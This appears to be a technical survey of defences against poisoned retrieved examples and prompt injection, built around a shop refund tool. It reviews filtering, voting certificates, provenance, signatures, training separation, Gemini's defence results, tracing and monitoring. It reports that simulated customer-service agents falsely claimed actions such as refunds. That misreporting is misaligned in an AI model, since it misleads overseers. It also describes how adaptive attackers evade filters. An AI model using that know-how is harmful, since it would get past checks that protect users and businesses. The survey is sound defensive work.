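Of the four filtering papers, only the one on GuardRAG reports a demanding test against an adaptive attacker. Jiao and colleagues first divided the five poisoned passages into two groups with different wording. This hardly helped the attacker, whose success rate on Llama-2-13B still fell from 76% without the defence to 6% with it. They then let the attacker write 15 candidate passages and use feedback from GuardRAG to choose the five that looked least alike. The defence then cut the success rate only from 77% to 23%, and the system answered 64% of questions correctly. Most customers would be weaker attackers because they get less feedback, but those who can see which of their claims succeed do get some.

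Cheng and colleagues also describe two of their experiments as adaptive, one with poisoned texts rewritten by GPT-4 and the other with texts rewritten by people. RAGuard missed at most 7.7% of GPT-4's versions and 2.3% of the human ones. It had missed 3% to 8% of the originals, so rewriting by hand made the texts easier to catch. This suggests that the writers weren't adjusting their work to the filter's scores, whereas a determined attacker would. Cheng and colleagues also don't report which of RAGuard's three tests caught the human versions, although the perplexity test ought to be weak against them.

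Edemacu and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker, but one of their experiments indicates how one might evade FilterRAG. When they made the filter count only exact word matches, the attack's success rate on MS MARCO rose from 9% to 26%, and they note that synonyms could get past such a filter. Kumar and colleagues have written code for testing groups of cooperating poisoned texts but have not reported results.

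Without this kind of test, a prompt injection filter can look much more effective than it is. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents. A filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack in the banking, Slack and travel tasks. Adaptive attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time in banking and 32.4% in Slack, but never in travel. These filters look for hidden instructions, which a forged ticket doesn't contain, so the results are only weak evidence about the refund tool.

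## Limiting how much any one example can count

Filters struggle to tell a forged ticket from a genuine exception, so the shop could instead accept that some forgeries will reach the model and limit their effect. It could include enough staff-checked tickets to outnumber the forgeries, or it could split the tickets into groups, have the model make a decision from each group separately, and take the majority decision.

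### Adding trusted examples

The defence in *ICLShield*, which appeared at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, adds trusted examples to a prompt that may already contain poisoned ones. It targets hidden triggers, like the ordinary sentence that made models call good film reviews negative. On the paper's account, the model learns two tasks from such a prompt, the intended one and the planted one. The odds in favour of the intended task are

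R = R₀ × pᵐ × cⁿ

where R₀ is the odds before any examples, m is the number of poisoned examples and n is the number of clean ones. Each poisoned example multiplies the odds by p, which is below 1, and each clean one multiplies them by c, which is at least 1. Under the paper's assumptions, the attack succeeds with probability at most 1/(R + 1).

Suppose R₀ is 1, p is 1/3 and c is 2. Four poisoned examples alone give odds of 1/81, so the limit on the attack's success is 99%. Six clean examples raise the odds to 64/81 and lower the limit to 56%. If the attacker then adds two more poisoned examples, the limit rises to 92%.

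A clean example may be much weaker evidence than this. A review without the trigger sentence has the same label under both tasks, so c can be close to 1. ICLShield therefore picks half of its additions for their similarity to the suspect prompt, which should contain wording like the trigger's, and the other half because the model already labels them correctly with high confidence. The developer needs a trusted collection to choose from, but doesn't need to know which examples are poisoned.

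| Model and task | Attack success, without → with ICLShield | Accuracy on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, film reviews | 47.6% → 17.2% | 94.7% → 94.4% |
| OPT-66B, film reviews | 100% → 76.4% | 87.6% → 68.6% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, news topics | 20.4% → 9.3% | 69.1% → 51.9% |
| GPT-4o, news topics | 11.8% → 2.3% | 89.5% → 88.9% |

*ICLShield* reports that its defence lowered attack success by an average of 29 points across its main tests on open models, compared with about 3 points for each of two older defences that try to remove the trigger from the text. But its effect on ordinary accuracy varies a great deal. On GPT-NeoX-20B, the defence cut attack success by 11 points and ordinary accuracy by 17, which few developers would accept. In the one model tested with different numbers of added examples, the benefit peaked at about six.

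The refund tool shows only four retrieved tickets, so adding six checked ones would ensure that they outnumber any forgeries. But the checked tickets would have to be relevant to the claim, and a shop that had six for every kind of claim would have little need to retrieve others. Outnumbering the forgeries also sets no firm limit on their influence, as the single-example attack on the linear transformer showed, because the model can give some examples more weight than others.

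### Ten groups and one vote

Voting puts a firm limit on any one example's influence by keeping the examples in separate groups. Suppose the tool retrieves 40 tickets and divides them into ten groups of four. It calls the model once per group, with the new claim and that group's tickets, and counts each answer as a vote. If a hostile ticket affects only its own group, it can change only one vote, whatever it contains.

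Let the leading answer have a votes and the runner-up b. The most that one hostile ticket can do is move its group's vote from the leader to the runner-up. After k hostile tickets, the leader has at least a − k votes and the runner-up has at most b + k. The result can't change if

a − k > b + k, or a − b > 2k

This is a certificate, a proof that the output cannot change if at most k examples are hostile. If the groups vote 8 to 2 against a refund, one hostile ticket could make it 7 to 3 and two could make it 6 to 4, but the refund would still be refused. Three could force a 5 to 5 tie.

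The shop needs a rule for ties. If a tie means no refund, an 8–2 refusal survives three hostile tickets, while an 8–2 approval survives two. This rule favours the shop because the attacker wants refunds.

The shop can check the result using only the vote it sees. If that vote is 8 to 2 and at most two tickets are hostile, replacing those two with honest ones could change at most two votes, so the same answer would have won without the attack. This requires the model's calls to be deterministic, because if the model picks its words at random, the same groups might vote 8 to 2 on one run and 6 to 4 on the next.

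### From training data to retrieved passages

The method comes from research on poisoned training data. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split a training set into parts, trained a separate image classifier on each part, and combined the classifiers' predictions by vote. They assigned each example to a part using a fixed calculation on its own contents, so an attacker who adds or reorders examples can't move anyone else's examples to a different part.

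On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the method could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted or removed training images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the figure was only nine. Harder tasks need more data, so models trained on small parts of it presumably make more mistakes and give the winning label a smaller lead.

An altered example can count as two changes, because it may move from one group to another. The shop could avoid this by assigning tickets to groups by order number, so that a dishonest agent who rewrites an outcome affects only one vote. Levine and Feizi did something similar for attacks on labels, and certified at least half of the MNIST images against more than 600 changed labels while keeping overall accuracy above 93%.

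*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to text a model reads while in use. Its system, RobustRAG, retrieves ten passages and by default has the model answer from each one separately. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B with at most one hostile passage. Certified accuracy is the share of test questions the system would answer correctly whatever that passage said and wherever it ranked.

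| Test | Accuracy without the defence | Accuracy with it | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| News quiz, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| News quiz, short answers | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 57% | 56% | 31% |

RobustRAG barely reduced accuracy in these tests. On another model, Mistral-7B, its ten separate calls took only 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as one ordinary call, because each reads only one passage. The certified figures are minimums, and real attacks did less damage. Under PoisonedRAG, the system answered 64% of the short-answer quiz questions correctly, compared with the certified 34%.

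Xiang and colleagues calculated these figures on a test set. The calculation requires clean passages and the right answers, which a live system doesn't have. With a plain vote, the shop can still check the lead on each new claim, but the lead shows only whether the decision could have changed, not whether it is right.

### Answers in free text

The certified share of quiz questions fell by half when the model had to write its own answers. The model might write "refund approved" when given one group of examples and "we'll return your money" when given another, and a program that compares the exact words would count these as votes for different answers.

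Xiang and colleagues limited the influence of any one passage in two ways. The first method counts each keyword once per group's answer, keeps the keywords that enough groups used, and prompts the model to answer from those keywords without the passages. A hostile passage can add only one to any keyword's count, even if it repeats the word a hundred times. The second method adds up the groups' probabilities for each possible next token. No probability can exceed 1, so one hostile passage can shift a total by at most 1.

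Long answers are harder to certify because a change to one word affects everything after it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) studied this for poisoned training data, using an ensemble of 20 models that voted on every token. For OLMo-1B, a plain vote certified an average of the first 6.1 tokens of a reply against one changed training example, but only half a token against nine.

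A developer may not need every word of the output to stay the same. Ghitu and Wicker distinguish stability, where an attacker can't change anything in the output, from validity, where the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. Suppose the refund tool can also refer a claim to staff, and its ten groups vote 5 for "no refund", 4 for "ask staff" and 1 for "refund". The lead is 1, so a single hostile ticket could at least force a tie. But an attacker who wants a refund has to take votes from both other answers. That requires three hostile tickets, which would leave 3 votes for "no refund", 3 for "ask staff" and 4 for "refund".

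This approach worked well when the output was a choice from a list. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of software tool use among 500 small models that voted on which of 150 tools to call. In the median case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to force a call to a wrong tool. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without this training. But running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3.

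For the refund tool, the simplest solution is to let the groups vote on "refund" or "no refund" and then have the model write the customer's reply from that decision, without showing it the tickets again.

### Agreement without a vote

A newer defence, *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), avoids most of the extra calls by checking for agreement in a model's internal activity. A small separate model reads the question alone and then with each retrieved document in turn. RAGSentinel measures how each document shifts that model's internal state and subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the shared topic. It then finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the shifts, which a few extreme values can't move far. It keeps up to half of the documents, those that agree best with this point and with their neighbours, and passes them to the main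 model in a single call. Ten documents require eleven passes through the small model and one call to the large one.

The table compares it with RobustRAG on Llama-3.1-8B. Each cell gives accuracy without an attack, then PoisonedRAG's success rate when one of ten documents is hostile.

| Dataset | No defence | RobustRAG | RAGSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 78%, 38% | 67%, 6% | 71%, 3% |
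| HotpotQA | 76%, 51% | 55%, 23% | 61%, 6% |
| MS MARCO | 86%, 32% | 79%, 6% | 72%, 5% |

Quan and colleagues describe the accuracy as competitive, which seems generous for a loss of 14 or 15 points on two of the three datasets. With Mistral-7B, though, accuracy did not drop on MS MARCO. TrustRAG, a filter they also tested, kept 81% accuracy on Natural Questions with Llama and let 9% of attacks succeed, so a developer who expects few attacks might prefer it. On Natural Questions, RAGSentinel took about one second per question, RobustRAG about three, and a system with no defence half a second.

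RAGSentinel also has a proof, but it relies on conditions that nobody can check while the system is running. Hostile documents must be in the minority, and the small model's internal states must separate them clearly from honest ones. Confirming the separation requires knowing which documents are hostile, so the proof doesn't yield a certified accuracy like RobustRAG's.

An honest majority isn't enough by itself. With four hostile documents among ten, the attacker's answer became more common than the right one. The proof points to a likely reason. Its limit on how far hostile documents can move the median grows in proportion to

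k / (k − 2h)

for h hostile documents among k. This is 1.25 for one hostile document among ten and 5 for four. Quan and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks, which raised the success rate on HotpotQA from 8% to as much as 11%, but the attacker in those tests had no access to the small model.

### When one group doesn't know enough

RobustRAG probably did so badly on HotpotQA because of questions that need more than one passage. If one passage names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace, neither alone is enough to answer where the film's director was born. Grouping passages together helps, but it leaves fewer votes. When Xiang and colleagues put three passages in each group, one version of RobustRAG recovered all 7 points of accuracy it had lost on the news quiz, but its certified accuracy fell.

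*PRA-RAG* (2026) uses overlapping combinations of passages instead of separate groups. On MS MARCO with a fifth of the passages poisoned, it reports 68% accuracy and 1% attack success with Vicuna-7B, better than RobustRAG. However, the overlap puts each hostile passage in several combinations. Ten passages make 45 pairs, of which one hostile passage affects 9, two affect 17, and three affect 24, a majority. If the ten passages were kept separate, an attacker would need six hostile ones for a majority.

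The closest test of voting on demonstrations comes from software that writes a small program from a few input-output examples, such as full names paired with first names. Si and Zhang (2026), in *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example*, split the examples into groups, generated a program from each group, and took a vote among the programs' outputs. Voting recovered the right program in every artificial task where one bad example would otherwise have changed it. But on a public set of more realistic tasks, the winner usually led by only about one vote even without an attack, and an attacker who knew how the examples were grouped reduced accuracy to zero.

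Unusual cases also produce narrow leads or wrong answers. Suppose an island customer claims a refund under the 60-day rule, and the 40 retrieved tickets include three island refunds, each in a different group. The other seven groups contain only mainland refusals. The groups wrongly vote 7 to 3 to refuse her refund, and the certificate guarantees that one hostile ticket couldn't change that result.

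The shop could tell the model to abstain when its group contains no similar case, as RobustRAG does. The vote would then be 3 to 0 for the refund, so one hostile ticket couldn't change the result, but two could. Si and Zhang show that no other method could do better from the examples alone. If two possible rules differ on at most 2k stored examples, an attacker who can change k of them can make the two sets of examples identical. Here the rules differ on three tickets. Changing one if the island rule exists, or two if it doesn't, leaves two refunds and one refusal either way. Any method would give the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one.

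### Material that every group sees

The certificate relies on each hostile ticket affecting only one group. In Si and Zhang's system, this holds only because they fix the list of program components before dividing the examples. If the software rebuilt that list from possibly corrupted examples, one bad example could affect several groups. The refund tool would have the same problem if a model summarised all the tickets and the developer put the summary in every prompt.

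Every group's vote also depends on the customer's new claim, so an instruction hidden there could change all ten votes at once. The certificate wouldn't cover this because the proof treats the claim as fixed. The shop also has to count copies separately, so a customer who files the same false story five times adds five hostile tickets to the count.

### What the search has to guarantee

The certificate covers one claim and one search. It guarantees that the decision stays the same whatever the hostile tickets say, provided there are at most k of them and each affects one vote. Xiang and colleagues assume that few retrieved passages are hostile, which they consider reasonable for web search because an attacker is unlikely to control all the top results. Their certified accuracy fell to zero when five passages in ten were hostile.

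Similarity search can easily break that assumption in the refund tool, as with the five hostile tickets among 10,000. A hostile ticket that enters the top 40 also pushes out an honest ticket, which may belong to another group, so it might change two votes.

The shop could fix both problems by dividing the store before searching it. It would permanently sort tickets by order number into, say, 11 parts and take the four closest tickets from each. A new ticket could then displace only tickets in its own part, so five hostile tickets could change at most five votes. A unanimous refusal would survive with at least six of the 11 votes. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) also uses partitions at the retrieval stage. But each part would hold only a fraction of the relevant precedents, making rare exceptions like the island rule even harder to learn.

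This limit still applies to tickets rather than people, so a customer who files 50 tickets could have a hostile one in every part. *ReliabilityRAG* gives more weight to documents from more reliable sources and proves separate limits on what a bounded number of hostile documents can do. To use weights like these, or to cap the votes one customer can influence, the shop has to know which tickets came from the same person.

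## Tracking where examples came from

A cap on one customer's influence works only if the shop can tell which tickets that customer wrote. The shop therefore needs each ticket's provenance: who wrote it, when and through which channel, who reviewed it, and what other text it came from.

One author field isn't enough, because the message comes from the customer and the outcome comes from the support agent. The toaster ticket with the false claim of six weeks would need an entry for each.

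| Field | Customer's message | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Customer 4471 | Support agent 12 |
| Channel | Web form | Staff ticket system |
| Time | 3 March, 10:14 | 3 March, 15:40 |
| Reviewer | Nobody | Shift supervisor |
| Came from | Nothing earlier | The message and the order record |

The agent and the supervisor both checked that the refund was right, but nobody checked the sentence about six weeks. A single field marked "reviewed" would not have shown that this sentence went unchecked.

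The system has to fill in these fields itself. In the FARMA attack on agents' memories, the attacker could write both the false notes and their source and trust labels, so the labels gave no protection.

The shop also needs a record of how it used each ticket. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in AI agents, recommends logging every search: the query, the items it returned, their original sources, why they seemed relevant, whether they were still valid, and the answers, actions and memories that followed. With such a log, the shop could list every refund decision whose prompt included a bad ticket. Staff would then know which decisions to recheck, but not whether the ticket had changed any of them.

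### Using the record

The simplest way to use source information is to filter tickets by where they came from. If the channel field identifies the honest reseller's tickets, one line of ordinary code can keep the reseller's 90-day rule out of the shop's refund precedents.

The shop can also cap the number of examples per source. Suppose a dishonest customer wrote the five tickets closest to his planned claim. With a cap of one ticket per customer, he gets one of the four places in the prompt instead of all four. He would need three accounts to win the equal-weight vote among four tickets. Extra accounts also defeat the reader who limits each source's evidence to a factor of 5. But each account needs its own purchase and its own support agent willing to approve a bogus case, which makes the attack slower and more expensive.

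A cap per customer would count only once the four late refunds made to one customer after a courier strike. But if the manager's goodwill decision had covered four different customers, the same cap would count that decision four times. To count it once, the cap would have to apply per decision, and the field recording each outcome's origin would have to name the manager's decision.

Tracking sources also strengthens the voting scheme with 11 separate parts. If the shop sorts tickets into parts by customer number instead of order number, all of one customer's tickets go into the same part. He can then change at most one vote, whether he files five tickets or 50, and a unanimous refusal still holds if five customers are dishonest. This doesn't protect against a support agent who records false outcomes, because her tickets are in every part.

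A system can also use a text's source to decide whether the model should imitate it or only consult it. The shop might present staff-checked tickets as examples and suppliers' pages as evidence. This should help with models that copy documents less readily than demonstrations, as Gemini 3.1 Pro does. Anthropic made a related change when it removed user memories from Claude Code's system prompt.

Finally, the author and time fields let the shop withdraw examples after an account is compromised. Suppose an intruder controls a support agent's account for two weeks, during which the account closes 300 tickets. The shop can suspend all 300 at once, compare them with the order records at a minute each, and restore the good ones within five hours. Without those fields, it would have to recheck every stored example.

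### Text made from other text

Models constantly turn stored text into new text, such as summaries, translations and saved cases. A cautious rule is that the new text gets the lowest trust level of anything that went into it:

trust(output) = min(trust(input₁), …, trust(inputₙ))

Suppose the shop gives customers' unchecked text level 1, staff decisions level 2, and anything that staff have compared with the order record level 3. A model condenses 40 tickets, 39 at level 3 and one at level 1, into a paragraph of refund guidance. The rule puts the guidance at level 1, even though the average is 2.95. This is the better answer because the level 1 ticket could be the source of a sentence like "late refunds are normal for kettles", and nobody reading the paragraph could tell.

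Under this rule, every case the refund tool saves would stay at level 1, even the correct ones, because each decision depends partly on a customer's message. There has to be a way to raise a case's level, such as having a member of staff compare it with the order record, and only the parts that person checked should be raised. In the toaster ticket, the outcome would rise to level 3 and the message would stay at level 1.

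Inheritance would also help with the bad record that an agent copied five times while serving other customers. Each copy would keep the original's low level and a link to it. A search restricted to level 3 would return none of the six records, and staff who found the original could use the links to find the copies.

Ordinary processing can easily destroy the record of where an example came from. A summary mixes many sources in one sentence. A rewritten ticket no longer matches the text that staff approved, so software can't find the original by comparing words. Asking the model to name its sources is an unreliable fix. *GenProve* (2026), which studies models that tag their sentences with sources as they write, gives examples of tags that become misaligned with the text, factual sentences with no tag, and tags that point to passages which don't support the claim. It is safer for the software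 around the model to log everything that went into the call and attach the whole list to the output. This is less precise, since a summary of 40 tickets then has 40 sources, but it doesn't depend on the model to report its sources correctly.

The record of where each example came from is lost again when the software builds the prompt. Until then, the program can trace every word to its ticket. It then joins the instructions, tickets and claim into one string, and the model receives only that text. A developer can add a label such as "unchecked, from customer 4471", but a customer can type "checked by staff" into his message. The software should therefore apply caps and admission rules before it fills the template, so that they don't depend on the model's judgement.

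### What a signature shows

A digital signature is a value that a program computes from a text and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. If the shop gives each support agent a secret key and has them sign each ticket when they close it, the store can reject any ticket without a valid signature.

| What happened | Signature check |
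|---|---|
| An outsider inserts a finished ticket into the store | Fails |
| Someone changes "no refund" to "refund" after the agent signed | Fails |
| The customer lied about how long he had the toaster | Passes |
| The agent recorded a refund that the shop had refused | Passes |
| An intruder signed with the agent's key | Passes |

A valid signature on the toaster ticket shows that the agent's key signed it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the six-week claim is true. The signature could do harm if the developer treats signed tickets as verified, because it would give the customer's sentence an authority the agent never meant to give it.

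The signature should cover the message, outcome, order number and date together. If it covers only the outcome, an attacker can attach a genuine signed "refund" to a different message. Signing a ticket number as well lets the software recognise five copies of one ticket as a single ticket. When a false ticket does pass, the signature identifies the key that signed it, so the shop knows where to start withdrawing tickets.

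### Training models to separate instructions from data

Another approach is to train the model to treat text differently depending on its source. *Know Thy Enemy* (Chang, Li et al., 2026) describes several such methods. StruQ and SecAlign train a model to refuse instructions embedded in untrusted data, and StruQ also puts the user's request and the data in separate, structured parts of the prompt. The instruction hierarchy extends this to more levels, including the system message, the user's message and tool outputs. When instructions at two levels conflict, the model should follow the higher one.

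Chang and colleagues' method, InstruCoT, trains a model to reason in three steps before it replies. The model lists every instruction in its prompt, judges whether each one violates the system message, and decides which to follow. Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, trained this way, resisted on average 92.5% of attempts to make them depart from their task and 98.0% of attempts to extract private information.

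All these methods assume that the model should read data but not obey it, whereas the developer wants the model to follow the demonstrations in its data. A forged ticket contains no instruction for InstruCoT's first step to list, so the tool would still copy the forgery even if the training worked perfectly. Training the model to resist patterns in its data too would weaken the influence of the genuine tickets as well as the forged one.

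A hierarchy also ranks levels, and all four tickets are at the same level. If one reads "refund" and three read "no refund", the hierarchy gives no reason to prefer any of them. It can help when the system message contains a rule that a ticket contradicts, such as the shop's 30-day limit. But then the developer also has to write in the exceptions, which the tool was supposed to learn from the tickets.

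### Gemini and the attacker who adapts

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 this way, using successful attacks paired with safe replies. In the paper's tests, an attacker hides an instruction in an email or calendar event and succeeds if Gemini sends out private information, such as the user's passport number.

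Shi and colleagues tested a fixed set of 1,799 attack prompts developed against Gemini 2.0. The prompts succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. When the researchers let the attacks adapt to Gemini 2.5, the strongest attack succeeded 53.6% of the time through email and 94.6% of the time through the calendar, compared with almost 100% for both on Gemini 2.0. They say that without the second test they would have wrongly concluded that the model was more robust than it was.

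The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which might explain the difference between those two figures. It can't explain the 18%, because the fixed set also used only tools absent from the training. That set differed mainly in that its attacks were old.

Combining defences helped. The team followed the untrusted text with a warning not to reveal private information. With it, the strongest attack succeeded 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0 through the calendar, and 6.2% on the trained Gemini 2.5. In the earlier tests, a description of prompt injection with examples, placed before the untrusted text, had little effect. The team suggests that position explains the difference, which fits the finding that one safe demonstration works best at the end of a prompt.

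The warning was also easy to write because the attack had one known goal. A similar warning for the shop would be a closing instruction never to refund unwanted goods after 30 days, which would block refunds to the island customers as well as the dishonest ones.

Gemini models that followed instructions better were sometimes easier to attack, so developers can't assume a more capable model is safer. The security training caused no noticeable loss of general ability. Gemini 2.5 is now an old model, and these results don't describe its successors.

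### Eight defences in more realistic tasks

Wang and colleagues used their MetaPI toolkit to test eight defences in 2026. They took tasks from three existing sets (personal assistance, customer service and command-line work), generated attacks suited to each task, and refined the attacks over up to 12 rounds. None of the defences gave both strong security and strong performance on ordinary tasks, although several had near-zero reported attack success on an older, simpler benchmark.

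The customer-service tasks, which involve food delivery, shops and travel bookings, are the closest to the refund tool. Without a defence, an agent running on DeepSeek-v4-flash followed 45.9% of the attacks, and it scored 96.0% on the tasks when nobody attacked it. Spotlighting, which inserts special markers throughout untrusted text and tells the model not to trust instructions there, cut attack success to 20.0% and lowered the task score only to 92.6%. That is arguably the best result of the eight, but one attack in five still worked. DRIFT, which places rules and isolation around the model, cut attack success to 18.8% but lowered the task score to 83.7%. Two defences that try to detect injections barely helped, with attack success at 43.5% for each.

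CaMeL treats the model as untrusted and enforces the separation in the surrounding system. It stopped every attack on the personal-assistant tasks, but the agent's task score fell from 82.5% to 33.7%. CaMeL may also be less secure than this result suggests, because Wang and colleagues had trouble delivering their attacks through its design.

They also found that, on the personal-assistant tasks, attacks that altered an action the agent was already going to take, for example by changing the amount of a payment, succeeded more often than attacks that added a new action. This is bad for the shop because the refund tool already has to decide every claim, so a forged ticket only has to change the decision.

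These tests used hidden instructions rather than poisoned demonstrations, but they suggest that if the shop has no record of where text came from, it shouldn't rely on marking the text as untrusted instead.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Sometimes the shop will discover a wrong decision before it finds the bad ticket. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, a system built for this situation. It starts from a user's report of a question and a wrong answer. It retrieves the five closest texts and uses a language model to judge whether each one is written to induce that answer, regardless of whether the answer is correct. It sets aside the texts that are, and searches again until it has found five that aren't.

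RAGForensics classified 97.4% to 99.6% of texts correctly across three attacks and three sets of questions. It needs full access to the store but not to the model's internals. It also needs a specific wrong answer to look for, so it can't trace attacks that cause varied, random errors.

Much of the same team then built RAGOrigin, which Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, tested against a wider range of attacks. RAGOrigin works through the store in groups of five texts, starting with the closest to the question, and has the model answer from each group. It stops once half of the groups no longer produce the wrong answer. Each text u in those groups gets the score

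RS(u) = (ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)) / 3

where ES is the text's similarity to the question, SC is how well a second model can predict the question from the text, and GC is how well it can predict the wrong answer. The three are first put on a common scale. A clustering program then divides the texts into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring one, and RAGOrigin blames the high-scoring group.

RAGOrigin was 97% to 100% accurate across two sets of questions and nine attacks. RAGForensics did about as well on attacks that planted a false answer, but its accuracy fell to between 22% and 58% on attacks that made the system refuse to answer. The accuracy fell because instructions in those poisoned texts misled the model that RAGForensics uses as its judge.

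Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, present a method called TRACE that needs no report, because it runs before the model answers. It measures the influence of each token xᵢ as

influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖

where y is a stock opening such as "Yes, the answer is:" and the gradient shows how much a tiny change to that token would alter the model's probability of writing it. TRACE looks for influential words that recur in several of the retrieved documents. It then repeats the measurement with each recurring word in place of y, and raises an alert if influential words still recur.

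| Method | What it needs | When it runs | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | The question, the wrong answer, the whole store and a model as judge | After a report | 97.4–99.6% of texts classified correctly |
| RAGOrigin | The same, plus a model that gives token probabilities | After a report | 97–100% of texts classified correctly |
| TRACE | The retrieved documents and the model's gradients | Before the answer | 88.1% of attacks flagged, with 13.2% false alarms |

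TRACE needs gradients, so a shop that rents a closed model can't use it unless it runs the check on an open one. False alarms are a bigger problem. If 20 of the shop's next 10,000 requests are under attack, a method with these rates would flag about 18 of them and about 1,300 harmless requests. Because of these false alarms, Chen and colleagues recommend TRACE only for initial screening. They also warn that it can miss a single poisoned document and may behave differently on questions with two possible answers. Refund requests pose another problem because TRACE ignores words in the question, and a customer claiming a refund will probably use the word "refund".

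RAGForensics and RAGOrigin have their own problem with the refund tool because they look for texts that support the reported answer. Few genuine passages in an encyclopedia support a particular false claim, but every genuine refund ticket in the example store supports the answer "refund". If the shop reports a wrongly approved claim, either method could easily flag the genuine island refunds as well as the forgeries. Staff would still have to compare the flagged tickets with the order records.

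Dishonest reports could lead these tracing tools to blame the shop's honest tickets. Suppose a customer complains that the refund tool wrongly refused his late claim, when the refusal was correct. The search for texts that support "no refund" would lead to the honest refusals. To identify complaints that don't stem from poisoning, RAGForensics removes the suspect texts and asks again. If the answer stays the same, it concludes that there was no attack. But the refund tool depends on its tickets, so removing the honest refusals might well change the answer to "refund" and appear to confirm the complaint. Both tracing studies base their main tests on honest reports.

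A log of searches makes the first part of this work unnecessary, because the shop can see which four tickets were in the prompt and check them by hand in about four minutes. Tracing software is still useful when the attacker planted more tickets than the prompt could hold. If there are five forgeries and room for four, deleting the four in the prompt lets the fifth into the next prompt. RAGOrigin searches beyond the retrieved texts to find these leftovers. A provenance record would also find the fifth ticket if the attacker filed it from the same account.

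All of these methods except TRACE begin with someone noticing that a decision was wrong. A customer will probably complain about being wrongly refused a refund, but has no reason to report being wrongly paid one.

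## Monitoring what the system produces

Nobody reports an undeserved refund, so the shop has to look for wrong payments itself. This table lists several things it could watch, and only the last requires access to the model's internals.

| What the shop watches | What it can reveal | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions and payments, using fixed rules | A refund that contradicts the order record | Wrong refunds that the rules don't cover |
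| A second answer, produced without the retrieved tickets | A decision that depends on those tickets | Lies in the claim itself |
| Test claims with known answers | A wrong decision on a similar claim | Poison aimed at other claims |
| Refund rates over time | A jump in one kind of refund | Attacks on a few claims |
| The model's internal activity | A pattern found in earlier poisoned answers | Attacks unlike those in the detector's training |

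Researchers have paid more attention to outputs that leak private data than to poisoned answers. The output-side defences in the survey by Mu and colleagues mainly address these leaks.

### Checking decisions against the records

Right and wrong refunds both consist of the word "refund" and a polite message, so a useful check has to compare the decision with something else. Ordinary code could flag any refund on unwanted goods that came back more than 30 days after delivery. It would also flag the island customers' refunds, and it would miss a customer who falsely claims that his kettle is faulty. But this rule only selects refunds for staff to review, so it can be much cruder than the rule for deciding them.

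Having a second model read the conversation is a poor substitute for checking the records. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 simulated customer-service sessions with agents from eight model families. In 36% of the 1,730 failures, the agent claimed to have taken an action it hadn't, such as issuing a refund. Five language models then judged whether agents had completed their tasks. Even with the full task specification, none scored above 0.65 at telling these false claims from real successes, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to treat confident wording as evidence of success.

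A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of sessions, it found 72% of the false claims, compared with 13% for the best judge, though half of its alarms were false. It also did much worse when Advani trained it on airline sessions and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. The refund tool's failure is different because the tool does pay the money. That failure is probably harder for a judge to detect, since the payment system would confirm everything the tool told the customer and only the order record would show that the refund was wrong.

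Fixed rules run quickly, but they can be useless if they test the wrong thing. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a rule-based monitor that takes a median of 7 microseconds per session. On three open models, it withheld answers on 13% to 55% of tasks but chose which to withhold no better than random. One of its rules, which looked for numbers, also matched list numbering and parts of dates. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites another set of monitors that caught most attacks in recorded sessions but also flagged 29.3% of harmless sessions.

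### Answering again without the tickets

The shop could also run each claim twice, once with the retrieved tickets and once without, and flag any claim where the answers differ. Three forged tickets that support each other can get past a filter that removes one ticket at a time, but the run without tickets excludes all three.

A difference between the answers with and without tickets shows only that the tickets affected the answer, as the developer intended, so the check would flag every genuine island refund. Without any tickets, the model also has little information about the shop's habits, and its second answer may be close to a guess. A better comparison would use a fixed set of tickets that staff have checked against the order records. A difference would then mean that the retrieved tickets had influenced the model in a way that the checked ones hadn't. This still requires a second call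 per claim, and it can't expose a lie in the claim because both calls include the claim.

### Test claims with known answers

Staff could write test claims, decide the right outcomes in advance, and send them through the live tool. Suppose poisoned tickets affect 0.1% of requests and the shop uses 200 test claims drawn like ordinary requests. The chance that at least one meets the poison is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

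The shop would need about 3,000 such claims to raise the chance to 95%. It could send 200 new claims a day for 15 days. Repeating the same 200 each day would add very little unless the store had changed.

It would do much better to concentrate on claims that are worth attacking. If late claims on unwanted goods make up 2% of requests and contain all the affected ones, then 5% of those late claims are affected. Sixty test claims of that type would meet the poison with a probability of

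1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

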